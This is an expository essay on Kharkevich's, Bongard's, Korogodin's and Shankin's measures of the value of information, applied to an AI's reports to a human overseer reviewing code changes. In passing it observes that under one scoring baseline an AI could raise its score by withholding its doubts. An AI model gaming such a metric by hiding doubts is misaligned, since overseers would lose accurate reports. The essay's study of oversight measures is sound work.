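# Soviet and Western measures of the value of information, applied to AI reports to overseers

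## The overseer's decision and the basic measures of information

The value of information is the amount by which a message improves a decision. It differs from the amount of information, which engineers count in bits and which depends only on probabilities. Between 1960 and 1965, Alexander Kharkevich, Mikhail Bongard and Ruslan Stratonovich each proposed a way to measure how useful a message is. They were Soviet researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Decision theorists in the United States, working on the same problem in those years, developed their own measure.

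An overseer is a person who has to accept or reject a piece of work that an AI has done, and who first reads what the AI has written about it. The proposals bear on how much that reading helps, a question that has become practical. The answer should be a number, so that one can compare two ways of writing the report, or find that neither is worth the time it takes to read.

Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, "led" means that the AI did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. None of the measured work ran entirely without people. Supervision can be limited on public code repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes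 to a program's code, that AI agents had opened in popular repositories. Of these, 84.0% had either no recorded review or reviews by other agents only, and people visibly took part in 15.9%. The share that somebody looked at could be higher, because maintainers may read a change without commenting.

A reviewer who does look often has little to go on besides the AI's own account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that the team behind it says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded sooner to AI agents' pull requests with more clearly structured descriptions, and finished reviewing them sooner. This is only a correlation, and a quick verdict can still be wrong. The measure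 needed here must show whether the verdict improved.

### The worked case: states, actions and losses

Suppose an AI submits a code change that is either faulty or sound. The overseer does not know which. Decision theorists call such an unknown fact the *state*. The overseer has two *actions* to choose from, approving the change and rejecting it, and a *loss* is a number for how bad an action is in a given state:

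| | Change is faulty | Change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 1 |

The loss from approving a faulty change is ten times the loss from sending back a sound one. The unit of loss is arbitrary (it could be an hour of an engineer's time), and the table leaves out the demand on the overseer's attention.

The *prior* is the probability that the overseer gives to each state before reading anything. Here it is 0.2 for a fault and 0.8 for a sound change. The 0.2 is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 68.0% of the pull requests from GitHub Copilot and 77.9% of those from OpenAI Codex, which leaves between a fifth and a third unmerged. These figures are only a rough guide to how common faults are, since a maintainer may reject a good change that nobody needs or merge a bad one. Acceptance also ranged from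 55.4% for performance improvements to 84.0% for routine chores. If fault rates vary similarly, a careful overseer would want a separate prior for each kind of change, though the worked case uses only one.

The *expected loss* of an action is its loss in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. Without a report:

- Approve: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2
- Reject: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

So the overseer rejects every change, at an expected loss of 0.8 per change, even though four in five are sound. If *p* is the probability of a fault, the expected loss is 10*p* from approving and 1 − *p* from rejecting. The two are equal at *p* = 1/11, or about 0.091, so the overseer should approve only when the chance of a fault is below about 9%, and here it is 20%. An AI that submitted work without reporting on it would be of no use to this overseer, because the overseer would reject all of it.

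### Report A and Bayes' rule

A *report* is anything the AI tells the overseer about its work, such as an explanation, a summary, a warning or its written reasoning. For the arithmetic, we reduce each report to one of two verdicts, a flag ("this may be faulty") or a clear. In Report A, the AI flags 90% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones.

Bayes' rule turns these error rates into the probabilities that the overseer needs. For a state *s* and a report *r*,

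P(*s* | *r*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(*r*)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the state once the overseer has read the report. On the right stand the chance of getting that report in that state, the prior, and the overall chance of getting the report, which comes from adding up P(*r* | *s*) × P(*s*) over all the states. Counting a thousand changes makes the same calculation visible:

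| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Clear | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 flagged changes, 180 are faulty, so the probability of a fault after a flag is 180/260 = 0.692. Of the 740 cleared changes, 20 are faulty, so the probability of a fault after a clearance is 20/740 = 0.027.

Although the AI catches nine faults in ten, a flagged change still has almost one chance in three of being sound. Sound changes are four times as common as faulty ones, so the false alarms add up even though the AI flags only 10% of sound changes. An overseer who reads a flag as "90% sure to be faulty" has confused the chance of a flag given a fault with the chance of a fault given a flag. A *calibrated* overseer avoids this mistake because their probabilities match the true frequencies, including the report's true error rates.

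A calibrated overseer's posteriors must average to the prior. Here, 0.26 × 0.692 + 0.74 × 0.027 ≈ 0.2. However the AI words its reports, they can't make such an overseer more confident on average that changes are sound, and can only separate the more suspicious changes from the less suspicious ones.

The overseer still rejects the flagged changes, whose probability of a fault is above the 9% line, but now approves the cleared ones, whose probability is under 3%. Report A therefore alters the decision on 74% of changes. Decision theorists call the resulting fall in expected loss the value of the information.

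### Entropy and mutual information

The count in bits comes from the American engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon, who published his theory of communication in 1948. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information* describes as a measure of the uncertainty attached to the value of a random variable. For a state *S* with possible values *s*,

H(*S*) = − Σ P(*s*) log₂ P(*s*)

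One can read the formula as average surprise. Learning for certain that an event of probability P has happened gives log₂(1/P) bits of surprise. A fault has probability 0.2, so learning of one gives 2.322 bits, while learning that the change is sound, which has probability 0.8, gives 0.322 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.722 bits. Entropy is zero when the overseer already knows the state, and with two states it peaks at 1 bit when they are equally likely.

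*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which the report lowers this uncertainty:

I(*S*; *R*) = H(*S*) − Σ P(*r*) H(*S* | *r*)

Here H(*S* | *r*) is the entropy of the posterior after report *r*. For Report A:

- After a clear, the posterior of 0.027 has an entropy of 0.179 bits.
- After a flag, the posterior of 0.692 has an entropy of 0.890 bits.
- The average is 0.74 × 0.179 + 0.26 × 0.890 = 0.364 bits.

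The mutual information is 0.722 − 0.364 = 0.358 bits, so Report A removes about half of the overseer's initial uncertainty.

A report is guaranteed to reduce entropy only on average, and in the middle line a flag raises it from 0.722 to 0.890 bits. The overseer goes from fairly confident that the change is sound to unsure whether it is faulty. This counts as a loss of 0.169 bits, although most people would say that the flag had told them something important.

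Information theorists also score each report by how far it shifts the probabilities, using Σ P(*s* | *r*) log₂ [P(*s* | *r*) / P(*s*)], which is never negative. On this measure a flag brings 0.816 bits and a clear 0.197, and the weighted average is again 0.358. The two methods give the same value for Report A as a whole but opposite answers about which of its verdicts was the informative one. Anyone who wants to score a single report, as opposed to a policy of reporting, therefore has to choose between the methods before considering usefulness.

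Mutual information also does not depend on what the words mean. If an AI flagged 10% of faulty changes and 90% of sound ones, the reverse of Report A, its reports would carry the same 0.358 bits, because a calibrated overseer would learn to read "flag" as "fine". But a newcomer who took the word at face value would approve mostly faulty changes. The losses of 10 and 1 do not appear in the formula either.

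### Statistical, semantic and pragmatic questions

One can ask at least three questions about a message. The statistical question, which Shannon's measures answer, is how improbable the message was or how much it narrows down some unknown quantity. The semantic question is what the message says, that is, which possible states of the world it rules out. The pragmatic question is what the sender meant to convey and what the receiver got from it. Whether a report helped an overseer decide is a demanding pragmatic question, because it also covers what the overseer then did.

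Shannon deliberately kept to the statistical question. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, a report issued by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) quote his remark that the semantic aspects of communication "are irrelevant to the engineering problem". They complain that other writers nonetheless drew conclusions about meaning from his theory, and they try to measure meaning directly.

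The two philosophers start from a small artificial language and list every complete description of the world that it allows. In their running example a census records whether each of three people is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible descriptions. Each description gets a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The logical probability m(*i*) of a sentence *i* is the total weight of the descriptions in which it holds. Carnap and Bar-Hillel then define two measures of how much the sentence says:

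cont(*i*) = 1 − m(*i*)

inf(*i*) = − log₂ m(*i*)

The sentence "*a* is male and young, and *b* is female and young" holds in 4 of the 64 descriptions and excludes 60. With equal weights, its cont is 60/64, or about 0.94, and its inf is 4 bits. The paper keeps both measures because intuitions about information conflict. For a series of unrelated facts, each as likely as not, inf assigns 1 bit to every fact, while cont assigns 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second and 1/8 to the third, because fewer possibilities remain for each new fact to exclude.

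Neither measure accounts for usefulness. Carnap and Bar-Hillel write that whether a sentence is true or scientifically valuable "does not concern us". A false sentence that excludes many possibilities scores highly. A self-contradiction excludes every possibility, so it gets the highest score, a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. An AI could therefore raise the semantic content of its report to the overseer by inventing details.

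Restricting the measure to true statements would exclude the inventions. The philosopher Ladislav Tondl recommended this in a Russian-language survey of the field, *К проблемам семантической информации* (Тондл, 1972). But the measure would still not account for relevance. Tondl gives the example of a doctor making a diagnosis, to whom the patient's symptoms matter and the colour of the ceiling does not. In the code case, a true list of the forty files that the AI touched rules out far more possibilities than the single word "faulty" and so gets a far higher score, though the overseer might prefer the single word.

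The theory also has difficulty with explanations. It assigns zero semantic information to the sentence "17 × 19 = 323", because the sentence is true in every possible description. More generally, a sentence adds nothing for a receiver whose existing knowledge already implies it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagine an "ideal" receiver who has perfect memory, knows all logic and mathematics, and draws every consequence at once. Suppose an overseer has the full code change on the screen, and the AI explains that a certain loop fails when the input list is empty. This follows logically from the code and the rules of the programming language, so the explanation would give the ideal receiver no information, though it could be the most helpful sentence in the report for an actual reviewer. Carnap and Bar-Hillel grant that such sentences are informative to some people in another sense of "information",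 but their theory does not cover that sense. The prior of 0.2 in the worked case likewise belongs to an overseer who has not worked out everything the code implies.

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka later brought the semantic measure closer to relevance. As Tondl recounts, Hintikka measured how much a statement *h* contributes to another matter *g* as inf(*g*) minus the inf that *g* still has once *h* is known. This equals the logarithm of the probability of *g* given *h*, divided by its probability without *h*. If *g* is "the change is faulty" and *h* is a flag from Report A, the result is log₂(0.692/0.2), or 1.79 bits. This measure relates the message to what the overseer wants to know, but it does not account for the loss from a wrong decision or show whether the message changes the overseer's decision.

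### Who proposed the competing measures

The Soviet proposals addressed the pragmatic question. Kharkevich published the first in 1960, a measure that compares the chance of reaching a goal before and after the message. Kopkin and Kobzarev (Копкин and Кобзарев, 2019) credit him as one of the first to formulate the concept of the value of information. Their paper, *Использование меры ценности информации Стратоновича для оптимизации гибких программ диагностирования технических объектов*, is about diagnosing faults in technical equipment.

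Bongard followed within about a year. *Soviet Cybernetics Technology* (Ware and Holland, 1963), a collection of translations that the RAND Corporation prepared for the US Air Force, reproduces the programme of Aleksei Lyapunov's cybernetics seminar at Moscow State University. The programme lists a talk by Bongard on the concept of "useful information" on 17 February 1961, with a note that Bongard had submitted the paper to the yearbook *Problems in Cybernetics*. Six weeks later Bongard spoke at the seminar again, on modelling recognition, and that May, at a symposium in Kiev, described a computer program that learned to distinguish tables of numbers built according to different rules. This interest in programs that solve problems shows in Bongard's measure, which concerns the uncertainty of one particular solver. Others in Moscow were also discussing information that spring, including the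 mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave a lecture titled "What is Information?" on 4 April.

Stratonovich's 1965 paper connected Shannon's bits to the losses of decision theory by working out the largest reduction in loss that a given amount of information could bring. In the United States, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had set out the expected value of sample information in a 1961 Harvard textbook. Ronald Howard named the idea "information value theory" in 1966. As Kopkin and Kobzarev summarize it, Howard's value of a piece of information is the worth of the decision made with it minus the worth of the decision made without it.

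## Kharkevich's measure: the change in the chance of reaching a goal

Kharkevich was a communications engineer who wrote textbooks on radio and signals. In a 1954 lecture he advised Soviet scientists to reject "cybernetic philosophy" but keep the techniques, and his five-page 1960 paper "On the value of information", in *Problems in Cybernetics*, is similarly practical. He argued that people usually collect information for some purpose, so its value should depend on how much it helps them achieve that purpose. He complained that the existing theory left out both a message's meaning and its value to the recipient. The CIA's *SCIENTIFIC ABSTRACT KHARKEVICH, A* (1967), a file of English summaries of his publications, includes an abstract of the paper.

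A message therefore has value only in relation to a goal. The literary scholar Boris Egorov quotes Kharkevich's illustration in *Из книги «Кибернетика и литературоведение»* (Егоров, 2005), a book chapter he finished by the early 1970s. A weather report is worth a good deal to a hunter and usually nothing to a card player, though it contains the same number of bits for both.

The value also depends on who receives the message. The mathematician Mark Burgin (2003), in *Information Theory*, sorts measures of information by whether they look for change inside the receiver, in the outside world, or in the link between the two. He puts the chance of reaching a goal in the last group. He also distinguishes what a message contains in theory from what a receiver can get out of it. His example is an encrypted message received by someone without the cipher. Similarly, an accurate report in a notation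 the overseer can't read doesn't change the overseer's chance of success, so its value is zero.

A self-contradictory report also scores zero on Kharkevich's measure if it gives the overseer nothing to act on, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory assigns it infinite information. Pogorelov (2012), in *Outline of a theory of semantic information and misinformation*, presents Kharkevich's proposal as one of several responses to that paradox. The measure does avoid the paradox, but Pogorelov probably overstates the connection, since Kharkevich's complaint was broader.

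### The formula, its units and its sign

Let P₀ be the chance of reaching the goal before the message arrives and P₁ the chance afterwards. The value of the message is

V = log₂(P₁/P₀) = log₂ P₁ − log₂ P₀

This formula appears both in the abstract in the CIA file and in Kopkin and Kobzarev. A message that doubles the chance of success is worth 1 bit, one that halves it is worth −1 bit, and one that makes no difference is worth 0.

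The logarithm makes the values of successive messages add up. If one message raises the chance of reaching the goal from 0.1 to 0.2 and another raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, they are worth 1 bit and 2 bits, and the whole change from 0.1 to 0.8 is worth 3 bits.

It also keeps the measure close to Shannon's. Egorov explains Shannon's bits with a colleague named Ivanov, who is in one of sixteen rooms. Four yes-or-no questions will find him if each halves the number of rooms left, and each answer carries one bit. Suppose a visitor wants to walk into the right room at the first attempt. The chance of success doubles with every answer, from 1/16 to 1, so Kharkevich's measure also comes to four bits. But if the visitor only has to leave a parcel at the correct end of the corridor, with rooms 1 to 8 at one end and 9 to 16 at the other, learning which half Ivanov is in raises the chance of success from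 1/2 to 1 and is worth one bit. The other three answers are worth nothing for this goal, although each still carries one of Shannon's bits.

Kharkevich's example, as Egorov retells it, is a fork in the road. A traveller with even odds of reaching the goal takes one of two roads and comes to a point where the road divides again. If half the onward paths lead to the goal, the chance is unchanged and the information has a value of 0 bits. If three in four do, the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the value is 0.58 bits. If one in four does, the chance falls to 0.25 and the value is −1 bit. Kharkevich suggested calling information with a negative value "disinformation".

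The name is misleading because the definition does not require anyone to have lied or even been wrong. Suppose a true forecast of storms cuts a hunter's chance of a kill that day from 0.4 to 0.1. By the formula, the forecast is worth −2 bits, though it did not cause the storm and the hunter may be glad of the warning. One could instead take P₀ as the chance the hunter would have had in the same storm without the forecast. That seems closer to what people mean by help, but the abstract defines P₀ as the chance before the message arrived.

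The formula can give odd results when either chance is 0 or 1. If the starting chance, P₀, is 1, no message can have a positive value, because the goal is already certain. If P₀ is 0, any message that creates some chance has infinite value, whether the new chance is one in a million or a certainty. A message that removes all chance of success has a value of minus infinity, and if both chances are 0, the value is undefined.

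Small starting chances cause a milder version of the same problem. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 is worth 1 bit, and so is a rise from 0.5 to 1. Over a thousand attempts, the first adds one success on average and the second adds five hundred. The importance of the goal also has no effect on the value. Egorov complains that Shannon's theory gives one bit each to a coin toss, a student's telegram home about an exam, and news of a battle between equal armies. The same complaint applies to Kharkevich's measure, because turning an even chance into a certainty is worth 1 bit whether the goal is to win a coin toss or a war.

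### Korogodin's variant

The radiobiologist Vladimir Korogodin later proposed a different formula for the same two chances:

V = (P₁ − P₀)/(1 − P₀)

The denominator is the chance of failure before the message, and the numerator is the amount by which that chance falls. Korogodin's variant is therefore the share of the risk of failure that the message removes. On the same numbers the two measures compare as follows:

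| Chance before → after | Kharkevich's measure | Korogodin's variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.002 | 1 bit | 0.001 |
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 0.09 |
| 0.5 → 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.015 bits | 0.5 |
| 0.5 → 0.25 | −1 bit | −0.5 |
| 0 → 0.1 | infinite | 0.1 |
| 1 → 0.98 | −0.03 bits | undefined |

Kopkin and Kobzarev write that Korogodin's variant runs from 0 to 1 and has the same properties as Kharkevich's measure. That range holds only for messages that don't lower the chance of reaching the goal. A message that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.9 scores −9.

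The claim about properties holds when two reports go to the same overseer for the same goal, because P₀ is then the same for both and both measures rank the report with the higher P₁ first. When the starting chances differ, the rankings can reverse. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 is worth over two hundred times as much as a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 by Kharkevich's measure, but less than a fifth as much by Korogodin's. Korogodin's scale seems more natural for an overseer who already gets most decisions right and wants to remove the remaining mistakes, since halving the chance of failure always scores 0.5. Kharkevich's scale suits a search in which success is rare.

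### Report A under two goals

To apply the measure to Report A, which flags 90% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, someone must specify the overseer's goal, and two goals seem reasonable.

Suppose first that the goal is a right decision, which means rejecting a faulty change or approving a sound one. Without a report, the overseer in the worked case rejects everything and is right only about the faulty changes, so P₀ is 0.2. With Report A, the overseer correctly rejects 180 changes in a thousand and correctly approves 720, so P₁ is 0.9 and

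V = log₂(0.9/0.2) = 2.17 bits

Now suppose that the goal is to approve no faulty change. An overseer who rejects everything is certain to achieve this, so P₀ is 1. With Report A, 20 faulty changes in a thousand get through. P₁ is 0.98 and

V = log₂(0.98/1) = −0.03 bits

In Kharkevich's terms, the same accurate report is worth more than two bits for one goal and is disinformation for the other.

The sign flips because outcomes count only as successes or failures under each goal, with no degrees of either. When the goal is a right decision, a missed fault is no worse than a needless rejection, so the 720 sound changes that the overseer can now approve far outweigh the 20 faults. When the goal is to let no fault through, a needless rejection is not a failure, so only the 20 faults count. The overseer's own view lies between the two goals and matches neither, because the overseer considers both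 errors bad but a missed fault ten times as bad as a needless rejection.

The figure of 2.17 bits also overstates the report's value. Without a report, the overseer rejects everything because missed faults do serious harm, even though rejection is correct only 20% of the time. An overseer who cared only about being right would approve everything and be right 80% of the time without a report. For that overseer, Report A raises the chance from 0.8 to 0.9, which is worth 0.17 bits. The other 2 bits come from switching from "reject all" to "approve all", which requires no report. An overseer who cared only about keeping faults out would reject everything with or without the report, so its value would be 0 rather than −0.03.

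More generally, a calibrated overseer who acts only for the goal being measured can't do worse on average with a report than without one, because the overseer can always ignore it. So if a whole policy of reporting has negative value, either the reports mislead the overseer or the overseer is also pursuing another goal.

A single verdict can still have a negative value, as in the example of the hunter's storm. The person who only wants to be right starts with a 0.8 chance of being right. After a flag, the best action is to reject, which is right with a probability of 0.692. The flag's value is therefore log₂(0.692/0.8), or −0.21 bits, although following it was clearly better than ignoring it. If P₀ is instead the chance of being right about a flagged change while ignoring the flag, which is 0.308, the flag is worth 1.17 bits. This second baseline is probably better for scoring individual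 warnings, because with the first an AI could improve its score by not reporting its doubts.

### Can a threshold on the loss repair the measure?

A defender of Kharkevich can reply that these goals were badly chosen. If the size of the loss matters, the overseer can set a goal of keeping the loss below some threshold.

For a single code change, a loss threshold adds almost nothing, because the only possible losses are 0, 1 and 10. A threshold that permits only a loss of 0 is the same as the goal of a right decision, which gives a value of 2.17 bits. A threshold that permits a loss of 1 but not of 10 is the same as the goal of approving no faulty change, which gives −0.03 bits. The overseer always meets a threshold above 10, so every report is then worth 0. If the loss from a missed fault tripled to 30, the overseer would still approve the cleared changes, and all three values would stay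 the same.

The defender does better with a budget for many changes, because the losses then add up. Suppose that an overseer handles 100 independent changes and the goal is to keep the total loss within a budget. The values for Report A are:

| Budget for 100 changes | Chance without a report | Chance with Report A | Kharkevich's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 2 in 100 billion | 0.93 | about 35 bits |
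| 80 | 0.54 | 0.999 | 0.89 bits |
| 100 | 1 | just under 1 | slightly below 0 |

The losses from the two errors now affect the answer, which is an improvement. But the value ranges from 35 bits to below zero, even though the report, the overseer and the loss table are the same in every row. The measure may suit a project that fails once it exceeds a fixed budget. Most review work has no such limit, and there the choice of budget largely determines the result.

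A more ingenious version of the reply is to draw the threshold for a single change at random, with every value between 0 and 10 equally likely, instead of fixing it. The chance of staying under the threshold is then 1 for a loss of 0, 0.9 for a loss of 1 and 0 for a loss of 10, so the chance of success falls in proportion to the loss. Without a report, P₀ is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. With Report A, P₁ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.972. The report's value is 0.08 bits, and any report that lowers the expected loss has a positive value.

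This repairs the ranking of reports, but only by writing the whole loss table into the definition of the goal. An overseer who has that table could compare expected losses directly. The number of bits is also still partly arbitrary, because drawing the threshold from 0 to 20 would cut it to 0.04.

### Where the measure works well

The measure works best when the overseer has one goal, every way of missing it is about equally bad, and the overseer knows the chance of reaching it without help. Suppose a program has a bug in one of its sixteen modules, and the overseer has time to inspect only one before a release. With no other clues, the chance of picking the right module is 1/16. If the AI's report raises that chance to 1/2, the report is worth log₂(0.5/0.0625), or 3 bits.

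The starting chance, P₀, matters less when the overseer only wants to choose between two reports. If a second report led to the right module a quarter of the time, it would be worth 1 bit less than the first whatever P₀ is, because P₀ cancels out of the difference. The overseer still needs P₀ to judge whether either report is worth reading, or to compare reports on different tasks.

Egorov doubted that people could often work out such chances. He pointed to chess, where attempts to give each piece a fixed value fail because a knight is sometimes worth more than a queen. His objection is weaker for repeated work, such as fault diagnosis, where an overseer can count successes over many similar cases. Kopkin and Kobzarev cite diagnostic programs based on Kharkevich's measure and on Korogodin's, but they chose a different measure for their own method because the existing ones left out the losses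 from a wrong diagnosis.

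## Bongard's measure: information that is useful to a particular solver

Kharkevich's measure takes the chance of success as given. Bongard tied that chance to the *solver*, the person or program working on the problem. A solver has a method and some beliefs about the answer, and a message is useful if it brings the solver closer to the truth.

Bongard's paper on "useful information" appeared in *Problems in Cybernetics* in 1963. He returned to the idea in a book published in Moscow in 1967 and in English in 1970 as *Pattern Recognition*. The book's appendix contains the picture puzzles now known as Bongard problems, according to the bibliography *References for Bongard Problems and Related Topics*. Each puzzle shows two groups of pictures, and the solver must find the rule that separates them. The pictures already determine the rule, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver would learn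 nothing from the hint "count the corners", but the same hint might let an ordinary person solve the puzzle at once.

The same message can also affect solvers differently. Suppose again that a program has a bug in one of its sixteen modules, and the AI correctly reports that the bug is in the code that handles dates. One engineer knows which four modules handle dates and searches only those. A second doesn't know and still searches all sixteen. A third has an out-of-date plan of the program and searches the wrong modules.

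### From trials to bits

The following steps convert this search into a number of bits, though Bongard's own may have differed in detail. Suppose the solver tests one answer at a time, picks answer *i* with probability *q*ᵢ at each attempt, and doesn't remember the failures. If *i* is the right answer, finding it takes 1/*q*ᵢ trials on average. The logarithm of that number is the solver's uncertainty.

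All three engineers start with a search of 16 trials, or 4 bits. The message cuts the first engineer's search to 4 trials, or 2 bits, so it is worth 2 bits to that engineer. It is worth nothing to the second. If the third engineer now has only a 1 in 64 chance of trying the right module at each attempt, the search will take 64 trials on average, or 6 bits, so the message is worth −2 bits.

For a whole class of problems, let *p*ᵢ be the share of cases in which *i* is the right answer. The average uncertainty is then

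N = − Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

This is the formula usually credited to Bongard. Useful information is N before the message minus N after it.

The formula averages the logarithms of the trial counts rather than the counts themselves, so uncertainty is lowest for a solver whose probabilities match the true frequencies. Averaging the counts would not guarantee this. In the worked case, where one change in five is faulty, a solver who guesses "faulty" a fifth of the time needs 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2 trials on average. A solver who tosses a coin also needs 2, so knowing the true frequencies would seem to be worth nothing. A solver who guesses "faulty" a third of the time would need only 1.8.

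The forgetful solver is a crude model. It needs 16 trials on average to search sixteen modules, while an engineer who crosses off each module after checking it needs 8.5. The trials are therefore best treated as motivation for the formula, which measures how much probability the solver gives to the true answer.

### Cross-entropy and the penalty for wrong beliefs

Today −Σ *p* log₂ *q* goes by the name of *cross-entropy*. Engineers use it to train language models, with *q* as the model's predicted probabilities for the next word and the actual text in place of *p*. It splits into two parts:

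− Σ *p* log₂ *q* = − Σ *p* log₂ *p* + Σ *p* log₂ (*p*/*q*)

The first part is Shannon's entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true frequencies. The second is a penalty for wrong beliefs, which is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

If one change in five is faulty, the entropy is 0.722 bits. An overseer who believes that half of all changes are faulty has an uncertainty of 1 bit, of which 0.278 is penalty. An overseer who believes that only 2% are faulty feels much surer, but has an uncertainty of 1.152 bits, of which 0.430 is penalty.

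A message can therefore help by narrowing down the facts or by correcting a mistaken belief. If it adds more to the penalty than it removes, its useful information is negative. Kopkin and Kobzarev summarize Bongard as saying that false information can have negative value because it increases uncertainty. This uncertainty is measured against the truth, since a successful lie usually makes its victim feel more certain. A true message can also have negative value, as the third engineer's did.

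### Report A, one change at a time

When the true state of a single change is known, *p* is 1 for that state and 0 for the other. The useful information is then the logarithm of the overseer's probability for the true state after the report, divided by the probability before it. For a calibrated overseer reading Report A, this gives:

| True state and verdict | Share of all changes | Probability of the true state, before → after | Useful information |
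|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, flag | 18% | 0.2 → 0.692 | +1.79 bits |
| Faulty, clear | 2% | 0.2 → 0.027 | −2.89 bits |
| Sound, flag | 8% | 0.8 → 0.308 | −1.38 bits |
| Sound, clear | 72% | 0.8 → 0.973 | +0.28 bits |

Each entry in the last column is also Kharkevich's measure for the goal of naming the true state, if the overseer guesses at random in proportion to their beliefs. Bongard's measure averages these values over all the cases. The earlier calculations with Kharkevich's formula averaged the chances of success first, then took a single logarithm.

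The two negative rows show the AI's mistakes. Clearing a faulty change does the most damage. It lowers the overseer's own entropy from 0.722 to 0.179 bits, so the overseer feels better informed, but the overseer's uncertainty measured against the truth rises from 2.32 to 5.21 bits.

The average of the four values, weighted by how often each case occurs, equals the mutual information, 0.358 bits. For a flag alone, Bongard's measure gives 0.816 bits, which matches the score based on the shift in probabilities, not the one based on the fall in entropy. Of the flagged changes, 69% are faulty. An overseer who still believed the figure was 20% would have 1.706 bits of uncertainty about them, and the flag reduces this to 0.890 bits. The measure is positive because the flag brings the overseer's estimate closer to the true rate, even though it makes the overseer less confident.

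### When the overseer is not calibrated

Useful information equals mutual information here because a calibrated overseer pays no penalty for wrong beliefs, either before the report or after it. In general,

average useful information = mutual information + penalty before − penalty after

The two quantities can also agree by accident, if the penalties happen to cancel.

The overseer who believes that only 2% of changes are faulty but knows Report A's true error rates gains 0.47 bits from the report. This is more than the calibrated overseer gains, because the report also corrects part of the mistaken prior. On average, an overseer with a wrong prior who applies Bayes' rule with the right error rates gains at least the mutual information.

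Mistakes about the report itself have the opposite effect. In the next table, every overseer starts with the correct prior of 0.2 and reads the same Report A:

| How the overseer reads Report A | Probability of a fault after a flag | After a clear | Average useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.692 | 0.027 | 0.358 bits |
| Takes "catches 90% of faults" to mean "90% sure" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 bits |
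| Trusts it to 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 bits |
| Ignores it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Trusts it to 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.28 bits |

By this measure, an accurate report can do harm if the overseer trusts it too much. The AI gets one verdict in ten wrong, and an overseer who trusted it completely would assign the truth a probability of zero in each of those cases, so the report's value would be minus infinity. An overseer can also end up trusting the reports too much without changing how they read them, for instance when the reports degrade (Report B).

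People's existing beliefs can even reverse a message's intended effect. *Information Theory* recounts the "Mr. Biggott" studies, in which researchers interviewed people after showing them cartoons that mocked a highly prejudiced man. About two thirds missed the point, and those who were already prejudiced took the cartoons to support their own view. The interviews recorded interpretations rather than probabilities, so we can't use them to calculate information in bits. But they do suggest that a single score for "the information in the cartoons" would have hidden the most important result.

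This dependence on the reader seems to be an advantage when measuring the value of an AI's explanations. If the note about the loop that fails on an empty list raises a reviewer's probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.8, and the change is faulty, the note is worth 2 bits to that reviewer. The same note would give an ideal receiver no information. A true list of the forty files that the AI touched is worth nothing to the reviewer if it leaves the probability at 0.2.

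### Shankin's model and disinformation

A later Russian model, from a 2004 monograph by G. P. Shankin, adds payoffs. Kopkin and Kobzarev describe the monograph as developing the ideas of Bongard and Stratonovich. Hetman (Гетьман, 2023) explains and extends the model in a master's thesis from Kyiv, *Дослiдження застосування моделей цiнностi iнформацiї в криптографiї*.

An observer sends a user a message that lists some possible states, one of which is the true one. The user already has a shorter or longer list of their own, keeps only the states that appear on both lists, picks one at random and acts on it. A right pick earns α and a wrong one earns β, which is smaller. If *m* states were on the user's list and *n* remain after the message, the message is worth

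S = (α − β)(1/*n* − 1/*m*)

Shankin's measure uses 1/*n*, the chance of being right at the first trial, where Bongard's would use the logarithm of *n*. Suppose a right pick earns 11 and a wrong one earns 1, as in Hetman's simulations. Narrowing eight modules to four is then worth 1.25, and narrowing two to one is worth 5. To Bongard's solver, each is worth 1 bit. Shankin's figures are more sensible if the engineer has only one attempt, because narrowing two modules to one raises the chance of a right pick from 50% to 100%.

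Shankin's basic model treats the remaining states as equally likely. Hetman allows unequal probabilities and lets the user pick the most likely state. In simulations with a hundred states of unequal probability, users who picked at random gained an average of 1.93 and 1.95 in two runs, while users who picked the most likely state gained 3.28 and 3.13. The simulation drew messages the same way for both kinds of user, so the difference came from how users chose a state, much as one would expect from Bongard's account.

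In this model a true message can never have negative value, because the user always interprets it correctly, so only a false message can do harm. Hetman, by analogy with Shankin's model, considers an adversary who knows what the user already believes and wants to do the most damage. The adversary's best message leaves out the true state but includes something on the user's own list, because a message that contradicted the whole list would reveal the deception. A trusting user is then certain to pick wrongly and loses (α − β) times their earlier chance of being right. With eight equally likely modules, the loss is 1.25, whereas a true message could have added at most 8.75.

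A lie can take away only the chance the user already had, so the loss is limited, and well-informed users have the most to lose. Under Bongard's measure the loss is unlimited, and a user who becomes certain of a falsehood scores minus infinity.

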